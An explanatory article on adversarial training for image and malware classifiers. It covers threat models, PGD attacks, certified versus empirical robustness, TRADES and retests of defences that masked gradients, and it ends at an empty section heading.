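# Adversarial training: how it exposes non-robust behaviour in neural networks, and why it cannot certify robustness

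## What robustness means, and what attacks and proofs each show

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to mislead. During training, a program searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the network then learns from those inputs paired with the right answers. The aim is adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning system performs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers assess a trained network's robustness with attacks and certificates. An attack is a search for an input that makes the network fail, and a certificate is a proof that no such input exists within stated limits. Attacks can be run on networks of almost any size, but proofs take far more computation and are often infeasible, so people may be tempted to accept a long run of failed attacks in place of a proof.

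### Early attacks on malware detectors and image classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary testing draws fresh inputs from the same source as the training data and counts the errors, which works as long as nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. That assumption failed early in spam filtering. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Dalvi and others showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up a fixed weight for each word.

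*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The target was a detector of malicious PDF files, which counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file and turns the counts into a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding content is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts, and only up to a fixed total. The attack computed the gradient of the score (the direction in which it changes fastest), took a small step that lowered the score, moved the file back inside the limit if the step overshot it, and repeated. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the most widely used attack in adversarial training, has the same loop.

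A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, missed almost every malicious file once the attack had added 5 to 10 keywords to each. Neural networks seemed much safer. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack's search stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling known legitimate ones, the attack evaded the same networks markedly more often.

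Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the phrase "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which worked on images. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that the network misclassified and that a person could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

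One small network for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.54% of images in its ordinary test, but adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Testing with noise alone would have made the network look much more robust than it was.

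### Threat models and perturbation sets

Whether a network is robust depends on what the attacker may do. With no limits, an attacker could paint a cat over a picture of a panda, and "cat" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore state a threat model, the rules they assume for the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide these rules into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Knowledge ranges from the full network with all its internal numbers (a white-box attack) to only the answers it returns (a black-box attack). They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since security engineers have long held that a sound method should not depend on its own secrecy. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make. They argue that a robustness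 claim without such rules is hardly scientific, because either no experiment could contradict it or almost any could.

The capabilities fix the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of one input that the rules allow. For an input x, a measure of distance d and a limit ε, it is

S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }.

For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, every colour value may move up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, and all may move at once. Researchers keep ε small so that the true class should be the same throughout the set, and any change in the network's answer is therefore an error.

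Let f(x) be the network's answer and y the correct one. The network is robust at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the perturbation set S(x). An adversarial example is an x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y. Since S(x) includes x itself, a network that gets the unaltered image wrong is not robust at x. The true robust accuracy on a set of test images is the share of them at which the network is robust.

### Why one failure refutes and a failed search does not prove

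In symbols, the claim of robustness at x and its denial are

robust: ∀ x′ ∈ S(x), f(x′) = y

not robust: ∃ x′ ∈ S(x), f(x′) ≠ y.

A network is robust at an input if its answer is right for every allowed change to that input. A single allowed change that makes the answer wrong produces an adversarial example, which disproves robustness at that input, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A failed attack shows that the answer was right at the points x₁, …, xₙ that it tried, but proves nothing about the remaining points.

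An attack leaves nearly all the points in the perturbation set untested. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can take up to 17 values (8 steps down, 8 up, or no change), the set has up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, members. A thousand-step attack tests about a thousand of them. The attack uses the gradient to choose promising points, but the gradient can be a poor guide, as it was in the PDF experiment wherever the score was flat.

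Zhang (2026) writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works.

Researchers disagree about whether failed attacks are evidence of robustness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that if a powerful adversary who is really trying cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen chance events will not do so either. These positions are compatible because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if an adversarial example existed. For random testing, this probability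 is easy to compute. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials will reveal a failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, just under 0.1%, so a clean record over a million trials barely distinguishes this system from a perfect one. For a gradient attack on a newly designed defence, nobody knows the probability. It may be high, or it may be close to zero, as it was for many of the PDF files.

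A certificate has to cover the whole perturbation set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such proofs, frames this as a minimisation problem. The network scores each class and picks the highest. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's, and the problem is to find the lowest value of this margin over S(x). If that value is above zero for every rival, no allowed change can alter the answer. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, does not need to find the exact minimum, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero is enough.

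A bound below zero is usually inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial example at x or the bound may be too loose. Szegedy and colleagues met this problem in 2013 when they bounded how far each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. They observed that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones would not show that any exist. The bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to about 790,000, which is far too large to certify anything of interest. A verifier is sound if it never certifies wrongly, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Complete verification takes much more computation as networks grow.

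"Certify" has a different meaning outside mathematics. An auditor can properly certify a product that still has faults, because the certificate records a judgement that the product did well enough when inspected against a standard. A robustness certificate is a proof that the perturbation set contains no adversarial examples, so finding even one would mean the proof contained a mistake. Failed attacks can reasonably inform an auditor's judgement, but they cannot prove robustness unless they try every point in the set. A correct proof about one photograph, meanwhile, gives an auditor very little reason to approve the whole product.

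### Bounding the true robust accuracy from both sides

Attacks and proofs err in opposite directions, so together they enclose the figure that neither can usually supply alone. Take a fixed set of test images. Let C be the images that a sound verifier proves safe, R the images at which the network is truly robust, and E the images that the network classifies correctly and that no attack has broken. Every image in C is in R, because the verifier never certifies wrongly. Every image in R is in E, because an attack cannot find an adversarial example that does not exist. So C ⊆ R ⊆ E, and dividing by the number of images gives

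certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues describe the pair as under-estimation and over-estimation of the same quantity.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks make it misclassify 300 of those 900, so its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A verifier proves that the network is robust on 450 of the remaining 600, so its certified accuracy is 45%.

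| Images | Number | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | No |
| Right at first, broken by an attack | 300 | No |
| Proved safe | 450 | Yes |
| Neither broken nor proved safe | 150 | Undecided |

The true robust accuracy lies somewhere from 45% to 60%. These are logical limits with no probabilities attached, so they give no reason to favour the middle of the range. If a stronger attack breaks 40 of the undecided images, the upper limit falls to 56%. If a better verifier proves 60 others safe, the lower limit rises to 51%, and 50 images remain in doubt. More work of either kind can only narrow the gap. The images have to be counted individually, however, because two attacks that each break 250 images may together break 300. Carlini and colleagues advise scoring each image against the attack that is most effective on it, rather than reporting only the average result of the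 single best attack.

A network may still be robust on an image that attacks fail to fool it on and a verifier fails to certify. Li and colleagues report that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify much robustness in networks hardened against attacks, but that complete verifiers, when the networks are small enough to use them, sometimes prove those networks highly robust. A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy may therefore reflect weak attacks, a loose verifier, or both.

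### Three questions that a failed attack leaves open

When an attack fails, a better search may still succeed, as one did in the PDF experiment. An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to the attack but the adversarial examples remain. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be ineffective. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a partial check in which researchers alter a defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples and then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness. A pass is less informative, since an attack might find planted adversarial examples and miss natural ones. A certificate rules out adversarial examples, but only for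 a specific input and perturbation set.

A certificate has no advantage over an attack on untested inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind cover a specific list of examples and establish nothing about any others, including all the inputs a system receives in use. Statistics fill part of the gap. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, the ordinary margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and the verifier could be expected to prove safe between 42% and 48% of further images from the same source. This estimate is an average, so it does not show whether any particular new image is safe. It also stops applying when images come from a different source, and it offers little comfort if the attacker can choose the starting image, because one weak image is then enough.

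Limits on pixel changes are convenient to define but only loosely connected to real threats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no known real case of an attacker who needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the same set-up a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult. Carlini and colleagues accept much of this but defend the game on narrower grounds. They argue that a network that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too, so a failure is informative even if success in the game is not. The PDF study took one of its rules from the file format, since keywords are easy to add and hard to remove. However, the experimenters set the cap on the number of additions themselves,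 varying it from 0 to 50, and a malware author can insert further comments into a file with almost no effort.

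## How adversarial training finds failures and trains against them

Training a neural network means choosing its weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute answers. The usual method scores each answer with a loss, a number that is small when the network assigns high confidence to the correct class and large when it does not. The method then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch of examples. In adversarial training, an attack first alters the inputs in each batch to raise the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

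### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single optimisation problem. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over examples x with correct labels y, it is

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed version of x with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that make this highest loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

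If the maximum loss over S(x) were low enough, it would certify that the network answers correctly throughout S(x). Under the usual classification losses, any wrong answer produces a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, so any maximum below that figure would suffice. However, the maximum is difficult to compute.

### A linear model, where the search is exact

For a linear model, the maximum takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the input is (x₁, x₂), the weights are (2, −1), and the model picks the correct class whenever the score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. At the input (1, 1), the score is 1. Each coordinate may change by up to 0.25.

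Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ lowers the score, so the worst allowed input is (0.75, 1.25), where each coordinate makes its smallest possible contribution to the score. The score there is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.313 to 0.576. For a general limit ε, the lowest score is 1 − 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the label can flip only if the allowed change exceeds 1/3. Here the attack has found the exact worst case, so its failure to flip the label proves that the model is robust at (1, 1) for ε = 0.25.

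One training step at the worst input, with a learning rate of 1, moves the weights to roughly (2.33, −0.45) and reduces the worst-case loss to 0.268. An ordinary training step at the same rate, computed at the unaltered input (1, 1), gives weights of about (2.27, −0.73) and a worst-case loss of 0.375. The ordinary step raises the score, but the attacker can still lower it by 0.75. After the adversarial step the attacker can lower it by only 0.70, because the absolute values of the weights now add up to less than 3.

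With only two coordinates, an attacker can move the score only a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that changing each of a linear model's n inputs by at most ε can move the score by up to εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The possible change therefore grows with n, even when ε stays the same. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights, it misclassified 99%.

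### Projected gradient descent

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one look at it settles the direction for the whole perturbation set. Neural networks contain units that switch on and off as the input changes, and the gradient changes with them. PGD therefore proceeds in small steps, like the attack on the PDF detector, and recomputes the gradient at each one:

1. Pick a random point in the perturbation set.
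2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each entry, and move each input value by a fixed step α in that direction.
3. Return any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and pass the last point to the training step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each repetition is

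xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

On the linear model, with α = 0.1 and a start at (1.1, 0.9), PGD moves to (1.0, 1.0), then (0.9, 1.1), then (0.8, 1.2). The next step would reach (0.7, 1.3), which is outside the limits, so the projection returns it to the corner at (0.75, 1.25). Given enough steps, PGD reaches the same corner from every other starting point.

This no longer holds when one hidden unit is added. Let the score be 2x₁ − x₂ − 30·max(0, x₁ − 1.2). The new term is zero at (1, 1) and at (0.75, 1.25), so both scores are unchanged. At (1.25, 1.25), the term subtracts 1.5 and the score is −0.25, which makes this point an adversarial example with a loss of 0.826. PGD reaches it only from a start where x₁ is above 1.2, a strip that covers a tenth of the perturbation set. From any other start, the gradient leads away from the strip and PGD stops at (0.75, 1.25), where the label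 is unchanged. A single run misses the adversarial example nine times in ten, and twenty runs all miss it about 12% of the time, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

Realistic networks have thousands or millions of such units. The worst case still exists, but the time exact methods need can grow exponentially with network size (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

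### From one signed step to PGD

The attack that is exact for linear models can also be used as an approximate attack on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but their optimiser was too slow for this to be practical. The fast gradient sign method needed only one gradient, so it could generate new adversarial examples against the current weights at every training step.

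Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its attacked version. The error rate under the one-step attack at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, so the gain came from the attack's search for harmful perturbations. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was 81.4%.

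Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity by tracing where a network's linear pieces begin and end. Images and their one-step adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network changed pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Although the attack works on many networks, the linear explanation does not fit what happens inside them.

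Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD, having found that networks trained against one large step gave no protection against several smaller ones. For MNIST they allowed changes of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and ran 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed 8/255 and ran 7 steps of 2/255. Each image got a new random start whenever it came round again in training. The networks that resulted had these accuracies on test images:

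| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One signed step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 3.5% under the 20-step attack. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 percentage points.

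Accuracy measured under attack is called empirical robust accuracy, and it falls as the search gets longer. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 20-step attack made the model misclassify at least 420 images that it had classified correctly under the 7-step attack used in training.

Mądry and colleagues argued that a still longer search would find little. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each sample image and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. The experiment supports the conjecture only for regions that random starts lead to fairly often, since 100,000 starts would almost certainly miss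 a region that only one start in a billion leads to.

Training against PGD also requires larger networks. Small networks trained this way assigned the same class to every image, although the same networks were accurate when trained ordinarily. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under the 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

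The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect directly. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these simply rescaled the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero. A small change to a dark pixel therefore disappears before it reaches the next layer. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the thresholds alone do not explain the trained network's resistance.

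### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The outer step treats the altered input as fixed while it changes the weights. That needs some justification, because different weights may have a different worst input. Mądry and colleagues appealed to a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in S(x) at weights θ, and suppose that a single input x* attains it. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, then

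∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x*, y).

When there is only one worst input, x*, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at x*, so a small enough training step at x* lowers the worst-case loss. The linear example meets this condition because (0.75, 1.25) is its only worst input.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Units that switch on and off make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on one. The requirement of an exact maximum is a harder problem, because PGD may stop at a local maximum. They replied that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region S′ inside the perturbation set S(x). The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to S′, which is a much weaker claim than robustness over S(x). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation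 Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on the method's results in practice. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a separate convergence analysis that also assumes a smooth loss.

Even when the attack finds an exact worst input, training on it can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary stating that a training step at any exact worst input lowers the worst-case loss, even if several inputs tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. Suppose two inputs tie with a loss of 1.0, and the step that lowers the loss at one to 0.9 raises it at the other to 1.2. The worst-case loss has gone up, and a smaller step would still raise it. The corollary's proof establishes only that moving the weights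 up the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but when inputs tie, moving them down the gradient can raise it too.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as collecting several adversarial examples for the same input and combining their gradients into one direction for the step. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But standard PGD training did better on networks with a common combination of components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Guarantees exist for special cases, such as Mianjy and Arora's proof in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that the inner search converges for two-layer networks with a modified loss. For the large networks that people train in practice, the evidence for PGD training is experimental.

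### What the training actually lowers

Let x_adv be the input that the attack returns. It belongs to the perturbation set, so

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≤ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y).

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points it finds, which is a lower bound on the maximum loss. De Palma compares this bound with the upper bounds that verifiers compute, which certified training lowers instead. In the model with the hidden unit, a typical PGD run returns a loss of 0.576, while the true maximum is 0.826. If 0.576 were the maximum, it would prove the model robust because it is below 0.693, but the true maximum is above 0.693 and the model is not robust. A training step at (0.75, 1.25) also leaves the hidden unit unchanged, because the unit is off there and contributes nothing to the gradient.

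Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and concluded that they were solving the original min-max problem. But this loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It could also have fallen because the network changed so that PGD no longer reached the bad inputs, which is the gradient masking described earlier. Their tests with longer attacks, and with adversarial examples made on other networks, are better evidence that much of the improvement was real.

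The loss is also only a proxy for misclassification. Suppose a network chooses among three classes, and an attack can choose between two allowed versions of an image. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, so its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. On the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the first version, which the network classifies correctly. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the min-max formulation itself and argue that the attacker and trainer should not optimise the same quantity in opposite directions.

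### TRADES and the cost of each step

The min-max objective counts only the loss on the attacked input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits total robust error into two parts so that a trainer can choose how much weight to give each. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong unaltered. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that have a point within ε where its answer changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, natural error was 10%, and boundary error was between 30% and 45% because 150 images remained undecided.

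Their method, TRADES, replaces both errors with losses that a computer can lower by gradient steps. For two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1, a score f(x) and a decreasing loss function ℓ, it minimises the average of

ℓ( f(x)·y ) + max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} ℓ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ).

The first term rewards a correct answer on the original input. The second rewards giving the same answer on x and x′, without using the label. It pushes the boundary between the classes away from the training inputs, whichever side they are on. A smaller λ gives this agreement more weight. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for more than two classes, in which the second term measures how far apart the network's class probabilities are on x and x′, and training uses a few PGD steps to search for the x′ that separates them most.

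Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% accuracy under attack, in a setting where a group of earlier defences had reached no more than about 47%. They also proved that their training objective is an upper bound on the robust error when its second term is maximised exactly. This guarantee does not carry over to practical training, because PGD gives only a lower estimate of that maximum.

To show that the two errors can conflict, they described a line of inputs on which the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfectly accurate classifier has 0% natural error but 100% robust error, because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% of each. This example is weak evidence about photographs, because the conflict depends on letting the correct class change inside the perturbation set, which the usual choice of a small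 ε is meant to prevent.

All of these methods take much more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary step runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. PGD training needs one such round for each attack step and another to update the weights. The CIFAR-10 set-up of Mądry and colleagues therefore takes about 8 rounds per training step, and their MNIST set-up takes 41. Running the strongest MNIST attack at every step would have taken about 2,000. TRADES adds some work because it also processes the original input. Training repeats the search at every step, while evaluation needs it only once per test image, so the search used in training is usually far weaker than one a later attacker can run.

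### What the search reveals about a network

An adversarial example exposes a specific failure and may also show what the network relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples come from patterns that predict the class in ordinary data but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input, within the allowed limits, to make y·g(x) as low as possible. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using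 any predictive feature, including non-robust ones.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images alone and tested them on ordinary images with their correct labels. With targets chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. When each class had a fixed target, so that its visible features were always paired with the same wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The small alterations must have carried information about the target classes that also holds for real images.

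In a companion experiment, researchers used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image so that it kept the features that network responded to and little else. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was substantially resistant to attack. On this account, adversarial training gives up some predictive features because an attacker can make them indicate the wrong class, which would help explain why it reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

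The main objection is that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the other kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. On a narrower point, Gabriel Goh found that some robust features leak into the relabelled images with random targets and account for a small part of the accuracy of networks trained on them. This leakage cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets, because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class.

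People may also recognize some non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small pieces of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are predictive but easy to tamper with. If so, networks differ from people partly in how much weight they give such details. Two networks that have learned the same fragile feature tend to fail on the same altered images, so finding the weakness in one helps predict failures in the other. Bugs in Nakkiran's sense pose a different problem for adversarial training because they are specific to one set of weights. Finding one doesn't help predict how another network will fail, and each change to the weights may remove the bug or create another.

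## Defences tested again with stronger attacks

Papers that propose a defence usually report its accuracy under attack. To retest it, other researchers take the trained network, keep the threat model its designers chose, and look for adversarial examples that the original attacks missed. Finding them refutes the reported accuracy, but a failed search does not prove it correct. Many of the defences that failed retesting had relied on gradient masking.

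### Gradient masking in one dimension

Suppose a model takes a single number as input, and the attacker may choose any value from −1 to 1. The score for the correct class is +1 except between 0.6 and 0.7, where it is −1 and the model's answer is wrong. Outside that interval the score is constant, so its gradient is zero. If PGD starts at 0.2, it stays there, so a run of a thousand steps tests only one point.

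The attack finds the failure only if it starts inside the dip. The dip takes up 0.1 of an interval of length 2, so each random start has a 5% chance of landing in it. The probability that 20 random starts all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Trying 24 evenly spaced points would be certain to find the dip, but a tester would have to know its width to know that 24 were enough.

A random start can be far less likely to succeed when the input has more numbers. Suppose the model fails only when every number lies in such a dip. A random start then succeeds with probability 1 in 400 for two numbers and about 1 in 10 trillion for ten. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, and even if the dip covered 99% of each number's range, a random start would succeed with a probability of about 4 in 100 trillion. The probability stays at 5% if the failure depends on one number alone, but a tester does not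 know in advance which case applies.

A search can still sometimes succeed despite masking. If the score fell towards the dip in small, flat steps, the gradient would be zero on each step, but comparing the scores at two points several steps apart would show which direction lowered the score.

### Early retests

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested a defence called defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). Distillation trains a new network to reproduce another network's class probabilities. During training, the new network divides its scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. After training it stops dividing, so its scores are far larger than an ordinary network's.

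Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can reduce the gradient to zero without changing which class scores highest. With two classes, a lead of 2 for the correct class gives it a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the lead to 200, and the probability then differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient of the loss becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner based their attack on the scores instead of the probabilities, and found distilled networks about as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

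In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradients were zero in almost every entry, so PGD made little progress. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged, restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

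Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used the term "obscurity" for the gap between a network's true worst-case loss and the loss a particular attack measures. They picked several defences they suspected of having a large gap. Where gradients were missing or useless, they estimated the slope from scores alone. Their method shifts every pixel a little up or down at random, compares the resulting score with the score after the opposite shift, and averages many of these comparisons.

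One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Stronger attacks reduced its accuracy from 15% to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with changes of up to 2/255. PixelDefend adjusts each image to look more like the training images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 10% with changes of up to 8/255.

A third defence had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks, all designed by people who didn't know how it worked. It used a second network to clean each image before classification. The original test used adversarial examples built against the classifier alone and then passed through both networks. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the two networks together, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

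Against a PGD-trained network, however, the score-based attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 51% accuracy where PGD left 47%. It broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had not. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", but there was no sign that PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Uesato and colleagues chose defences they expected to fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sampled more systematically, examining the nine papers at one leading machine-learning conference that claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

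Athalye and colleagues chose each attack according to why the gradient was useless. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. They ran the network normally to get its answer, but replaced the encoding with a similar smooth function when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0%.

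Other defences changed each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw could mislead an attack on the next. The attack on these defences averaged gradients over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation. It reduced the accuracy of a network that randomly resized and padded its images from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack on an image counted as a success only if the network misclassified it in all ten trials. PixelDefend adjusted images in a long series of steps that made gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues again used a smooth substitute and reduced its accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues had reached without gradients.

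The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. The network trained with PGD by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to about 8/255, in line with the original claim. The other had about 15% accuracy at half that limit, but its developers had claimed little more. Athalye and colleagues noted that PGD training was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against one measure of distance gave only limited protection under others.

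### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

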